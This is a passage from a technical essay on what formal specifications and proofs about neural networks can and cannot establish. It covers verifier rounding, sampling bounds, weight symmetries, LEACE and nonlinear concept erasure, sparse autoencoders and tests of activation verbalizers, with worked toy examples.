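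VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the choice explicit through its number types. An author who declares variables as "real" accepts that the result may be wrong for the program. Roy and colleagues included this option because leaving it out would have made many existing solvers non-compliant. Fewer tools can answer queries with a type such as float32. General software verifiers can in principle analyse the program, but they scale poorly to code as large as a neural network's.

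The verifier also uses rounded arithmetic. When Marabou returns "unsatisfiable", it can produce a proof for a separate checker, but the checker that comes with it rounds too. Another checker, written in the language Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but is slower.

### Weaker guarantees for larger networks

An incomplete verifier calculates bounds without splitting into cases. Any property it proves holds over the whole scope, and the method scales much better, but it often returns no answer. In the example with m, it could show only that m is at most 5, which neither proves nor refutes the claim that m is 0.

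Another option is to check the property over a smaller region. More units stay either active or inactive throughout a small ball around one image or hidden state than throughout a broad region, so the proof takes less computation. But the small ball also covers fewer of the inputs the network will receive, as with the balls around MNIST images.

Random sampling works for a network of any size, since each test requires only one run. The earlier bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, after n random tests without a failure, also applies to internal properties. But sampling cannot rule out rare failures. For example, the property "h2 is at most 9.99" fails in network A only when x is below −9.99. If x is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, 1,000 random inputs have a 61 per cent chance of missing the failure, while a verifier finds it immediately.

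Sampling also ties the guarantee to one distribution of inputs. The tester should draw inputs and let the network compute the hidden states, because states drawn at random from a box would mostly be unreachable. The tester must also fix the property before the test. If researchers mine a rule from the same data they use to count exceptions, the bound doesn't apply, which is why the CLIP rules could look perfect in training and fail afterwards.

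Testing many rules at once loosens the upper bound on each rule's failure rate only modestly. For 1,000 rules chosen in advance, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 10/n, where n is the number of inputs tested, with 95 per cent confidence that it holds for every rule that passes. Researchers can therefore test many internal properties of a language model with little more computation than running the model requires, as long as they can accept a small rate of undetected failures and future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs.

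## What can a true formula about a network fail to describe?

Even if a verifier could instantly and correctly decide whether any formula about any network is true, someone would still have to choose which formula to check. A poorly chosen formula can be true and still describe the network badly.

### The same function in other coordinates

If we change network A so that h1 = ReLU(2x) and y = h1/2 + h2, the first unit's activation is always twice what it was, because ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x). The halved outgoing weight cancels this change, so every output stays the same. But at x = 0.4, h1 rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so "h1 is at least 0.5" goes from false to true.

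The same trick works for any ReLU unit and any positive number. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) names this rescaling and the reordering of units as the two main kinds of change that preserve the function of a fully connected ReLU network. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use others too, such as replacing a unit with two copies that each have half its outgoing weight. Different properties of network A survive different changes:

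| Property, true of the original A | h1 doubled | Units swapped | h2 duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 is at most 10 | false | true | true |
| h2 is positive exactly when x is negative | true | false | true |
| No two hidden units are both positive | true | true | false |
| Some hidden unit is positive exactly when x is negative | true | true | true |

The property in the last row still holds after all three changes, but network B lacks it and gives the same outputs between −10 and 10. Anyone writing a specification therefore has to decide which changes should leave it true.

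Knowing the network's design narrows the possibilities. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that, for a set of weights with positive volume in the space of all possible weights, rescaling and reordering are the only changes that preserve the function. Network A is an example if the scope includes every real number. A network with only two hidden ReLU units, whose output is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, can compute the absolute value only if one unit is on to the right of zero and the other is on to the left. The function and the design together therefore guarantee the property in the last row. Other networks have further symmetries, so this argument has to be made separately for each network.

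An author can also write formulas that rescaling doesn't affect. "h1 times its outgoing weight is at least 0.5" is false at x = 0.4 in both versions of network A, since the product is 0.4 in each. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) applies this idea to the weights by describing a network in terms of its paths from input to output. In network A, the weights on the path through h1 are 1 and 1 before the change and 2 and ½ after it, so their product is 1 in both cases.

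Larger networks allow stranger changes. In a network without activation functions, one can rotate, stretch or shear the whole hidden state and have the next layer undo the change. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden states for a small classification task in the shape of an elephant. They also altered a ReLU network for handwritten digits until its activations on 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted label stayed the same for every image in the training set.

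Braun and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why ordinary training is unlikely to produce contrived hidden states. They proved that, among two-layer linear networks that solve a task equally well, the ones least sensitive to noise in their weights all have the same pattern of similarities between hidden states. A specification such as "the states for two cats are more alike than the states for a cat and a truck" might therefore be more stable than one about single units. But a network can be robust to noisy inputs or accurate on new data without having this pattern, so an engineer would need some other reason to think that a particular network has it.

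### Specifications after retraining

Retraining can change the coordinates of a network's hidden states along with the function it computes. Braun and colleagues simulated a change in coordinates alone by randomly changing a linear network's weights while keeping its outputs the same. A linear decoder trained on the original hidden states rapidly lost accuracy. They didn't retrain the network on new data, so the simulation doesn't show how quickly probes go out of date in practice.

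A formula that stays true after an update while its meaning changes is more dangerous than one that becomes false, because the verifier will report only the false one. The probe for network A outputs "negative" when h2 − h1 is above zero, and the formula "if the probe outputs 'negative', then y is positive" is true. If an update swaps the hidden units, the formula is still true and the verifier would still prove it, but the probe now outputs "negative" exactly when x is positive. Engineers can catch this by keeping labelled examples with the specification and testing the probe on them after every update.

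### Who is reading the state?

No unit in network B is positive exactly when x is negative, but g2 − 10 equals x throughout the scope. Whether the hidden layer "contains" the sign of x therefore depends on the method used to read it from the units.

A single predictor that recovers a concept from a network's hidden states proves that the information is present. A claim that the information is absent has to cover every predictor of some kind, so it should specify which kind. Belrose and colleagues prove such a claim for linear predictors in *LEACE* (2023). Their method, least-squares concept erasure, edits hidden states so that none of these predictors can do better than a constant guess on a chosen concept.

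"Better" here means a lower average loss, and the theorem covers every loss that is convex in the reader's score, including the usual ones for training probes. Linear readers all fail to beat a constant guess exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept. Equal averages are enough because, if we group the states by concept value, a linear reader's average score over a group equals its score at the group's average state. For a convex loss, the average loss over the group is never lower than the loss at that average score. If all groups have the same average state, they also have the same average score, so the reader can't do better than guessing that score every time.

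Many edits would make the averages equal. Among those that consist of a linear map plus a constant, LEACE uses the one that changes the states least in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes a single direction.

Suppose we want to erase the concept "x is more than 5 away from zero" from network B, using four inputs:

| x | More than 5 from zero? | State before | State after LEACE |
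|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | yes | (0, 2) | (−1.5, 2) |
| −2 | no | (0, 8) | (1.5, 8) |
| 2 | no | (2, 12) | (3.5, 12) |
| 8 | yes | (8, 18) | (6.5, 18) |

Before the edit, g1 averages 4 in the "yes" group and 1 in the "no" group. LEACE leaves g2 alone and replaces g1 with its best linear prediction from g2, so both groups average (2.5, 10). A linear probe trained in the usual way on the edited states would give all four states the same score. But checking whether g2 is more than 5 away from 10 still gives the right answer for every state. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) has a similar example, also with two points in each group.

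Even the linear rule "yes if g2 is above 15" is right for three of the four inputs, while a constant guess is right for two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of wrong answers isn't a convex loss. LEACE therefore doesn't guarantee that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

### Absent overall, present within groups

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies another gap between the theorem and what people might want from it. Hospitals may share a model's activations instead of the X-rays, so that others can train a classifier for collapsed lungs. They may also want to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In the collection studied, 88 per cent of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without.

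A hypothetical score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and it averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. One way to equalise the averages is to lower the score by 0.77 for every image with a tube. But then, among patients with a collapsed lung, the score is 0.23 for those with a tube and 1 for those without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether the patient was treated with a tube.

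He and colleagues prove that if two labels are associated, an edit can hide the first from linear readers both overall and within each value of the second only if it also removes the linear signal for the second. On the real X-rays, chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE. Their own version of the method equalises the averages within each diagnosis but not overall. Like LEACE, it guarantees this only for the data used to fit it, so new patients' averages may differ slightly.

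### Stronger readers

Hiding a concept from non-linear readers is harder and usually destroys more. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tried to remove gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. Their readers were small non-linear networks:

| Version of the representations | Gender read correctly | Occupation read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
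| Milder edit | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Stronger edit | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Low accuracy shows only that these readers failed. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that some readers in earlier work failed mainly because they were hard to train, although the information was still there. The paper therefore tries ten readers on each method and reports the best result. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against non-linear readers that holds only if the edited states are statistically independent of the concept, which is hard to establish from a sample.

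In the worst case, a network could encode a concept cryptographically, so that the information is mathematically present but no practical reader could extract it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can hide a concept from all non-linear readers without damaging other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

It is best for the claim to name the readers it covers, as in "no linear reader of layer 12 can beat a constant guess on this dataset". If the question is what the network itself uses, the relevant reader is the rest of the network, and we can test it by editing the states and measuring the effect. Belrose and colleagues did this by erasing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while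 erasing random directions had no visible effect. An older linear method raised the error to 3.24, which they attribute to collateral damage. Both methods target linearly readable information about the same concept, so the estimate of how much the model relies on that information depends heavily on the erasure method.

### Features without names

The examples so far assume that people already have a word for what the formula describes. Networks may also represent things for which people have no word. They may represent more things than they have units, which researchers call superposition. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks learn to use superposition when each feature is rarely present.

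Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three topics, French, chess and cooking. It can assign them three directions at equal angles:

- French: (1, 0)
- chess: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text is only about chess, the hidden state is (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot product is 1 with the chess direction and −0.5 with each of the other two, so the topic is easy to identify. But no single unit stands for chess, and a formula such as "unit 1 is negative" is true of both chess and cooking.

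The scheme fails when topics occur together. A text about chess and cooking gives the state (−1, 0), where each of the two topics reads only 0.5. A text about all three topics gives (0, 0), the same state as a text about none of them, so no reader could distinguish the two. Superposition therefore works only if such combinations are rare.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition by giving each feature its own unit. In this example, it could have three units, each computing the ReLU of the reading for one topic. The predicate "the chess unit is above 0.6" is then a statement about a weighted sum and a ReLU, which existing specification languages can express. It is harder to establish whether the units form a usable vocabulary.

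An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct hidden states accurately with few active units, which may not produce the units people want. If chess and cooking often appear together, the autoencoder can reconstruct (−1, 0) more accurately by giving the pair a unit of its own. That unit has no ordinary name. A specification can still refer to it by number, but then a reader doesn't know what the specification requires, and calling the unit "chess" would make the formula readable but wrong.

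The vocabulary also depends on the random weights an autoencoder starts with. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from the same model learned different features when only those starting weights changed. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 units on part of Llama-3-8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. A specification about one of the other features would have no counterpart in the second autoencoder, even though the language model was the same.

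An autoencoder may not be worth using when people already know which concept they want to detect. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes, including in cases with few examples or unreliable labels. The features helped on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. They seem more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. An engineer could then collect labelled examples of such a concept, train a separate probe on them, and measure its errors.

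An autoencoder reconstructs a network's hidden states only approximately, and the network still computes with the part the reconstruction misses. A formula about the autoencoder's units doesn't constrain that part, even if every unit is labeled perfectly.

### Inputs that nobody can define

A proof also applies only to a specified set of inputs, ideally all those the network will receive in use. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls this ideal set the data manifold. In most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of it, so specifications usually cover small regions around the training inputs. A training set may contain hundreds of millions of items, too many to write into a formula. Vehicle and the verification platform CAISAR let a specification refer to a dataset file, which keeps the formula short but doesn't make the dataset more representative.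 Larger regions would cover more new photographs, but also more of the meaningless images that verifiers return as counterexamples.

The same paper argues that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs outside the data manifold, because by definition the network doesn't encounter them in normal operation. This is reasonable for a sensor with known limits, but less convincing for a language model, because some users deliberately send it inputs that its developers didn't expect, and these are then among the inputs it encounters.

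Engineers can check whether each input lies within the proof's scope while the system runs. Network B gives a wrong answer at x = −12, but testing whether x lies in the proven range would catch this input before anyone relied on the output. However, if the scope is a collection of small balls, most new images will fail the test, so the proof will rarely apply.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

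Researchers can ask a second language model to describe the activations of the first, without choosing a vocabulary and a scope in advance. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. Patchscopes inserts the activation at one token into the second model, called the verbalizer, while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations at all tokens into a verbalizer trained to answer questions about them.

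They wanted to know whether the answers contain privileged information, meaning information that is available from the activations but not from simply prompting the model. They first repeated a common test, in which the verbalizer has to supply facts such as a country's currency. For comparison, they gave an untrained copy of the model the original text and no activations:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
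|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Access to the activations gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LIT on most tasks. A verbalizer could therefore pass this kind of test by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

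To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained only the target model on them. When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT identified the country 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3 per cent. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on everything.

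They then reversed the setup, so that the verbalizer had learned the facts about the invented people and the target model hadn't. A faithful description of the target's activations should have contained none of these facts. The verbalizers still gave the "right" answer in 12 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the method and the attribute. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Li and colleagues also counted Patchscopes as correct if any of its outputs, one for each layer of the verbalizer, contained the answer, which gave it many chances to be right.

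The zero scores are also slightly ambiguous because they would be a failure of the verbalizer only if the target's activations contained the facts in a readable form. In a later version of the experiment, linear probes recovered the attributes only 18 to 38 per cent of the time, so the information may have been hard for any method to extract. The study also covers only two methods and models with about eight billion parameters. It shows that earlier successes didn't establish what people thought they did, but it doesn't show that verbalizers can't work.

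Verbal descriptions are attractive because a verbalizer can describe any activation on any input, in whole sentences, without a list of concepts. It might output "the user is probably lying about the invoice", whereas someone training a probe would have to think of that possibility first and collect examples of it.

It lacks a rule for when such a sentence is true of a hidden state, so a verifier would have no definition of a counterexample to the sentence about the invoice. One could define a predicate as "the verbalizer answers yes to this question", with the verbalizer's weights and prompt fixed. That would be formally exact, but it would specify only the verbalizer's output, and the experiments with invented people show that this output can describe the hidden state very inaccurately.

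Li and colleagues suggest a better test, using questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently given the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, its own knowledge can't easily explain the change. Engineers could use descriptions that pass this test to help decide which probes to build, then check those probes on labelled examples before using them in a formula.
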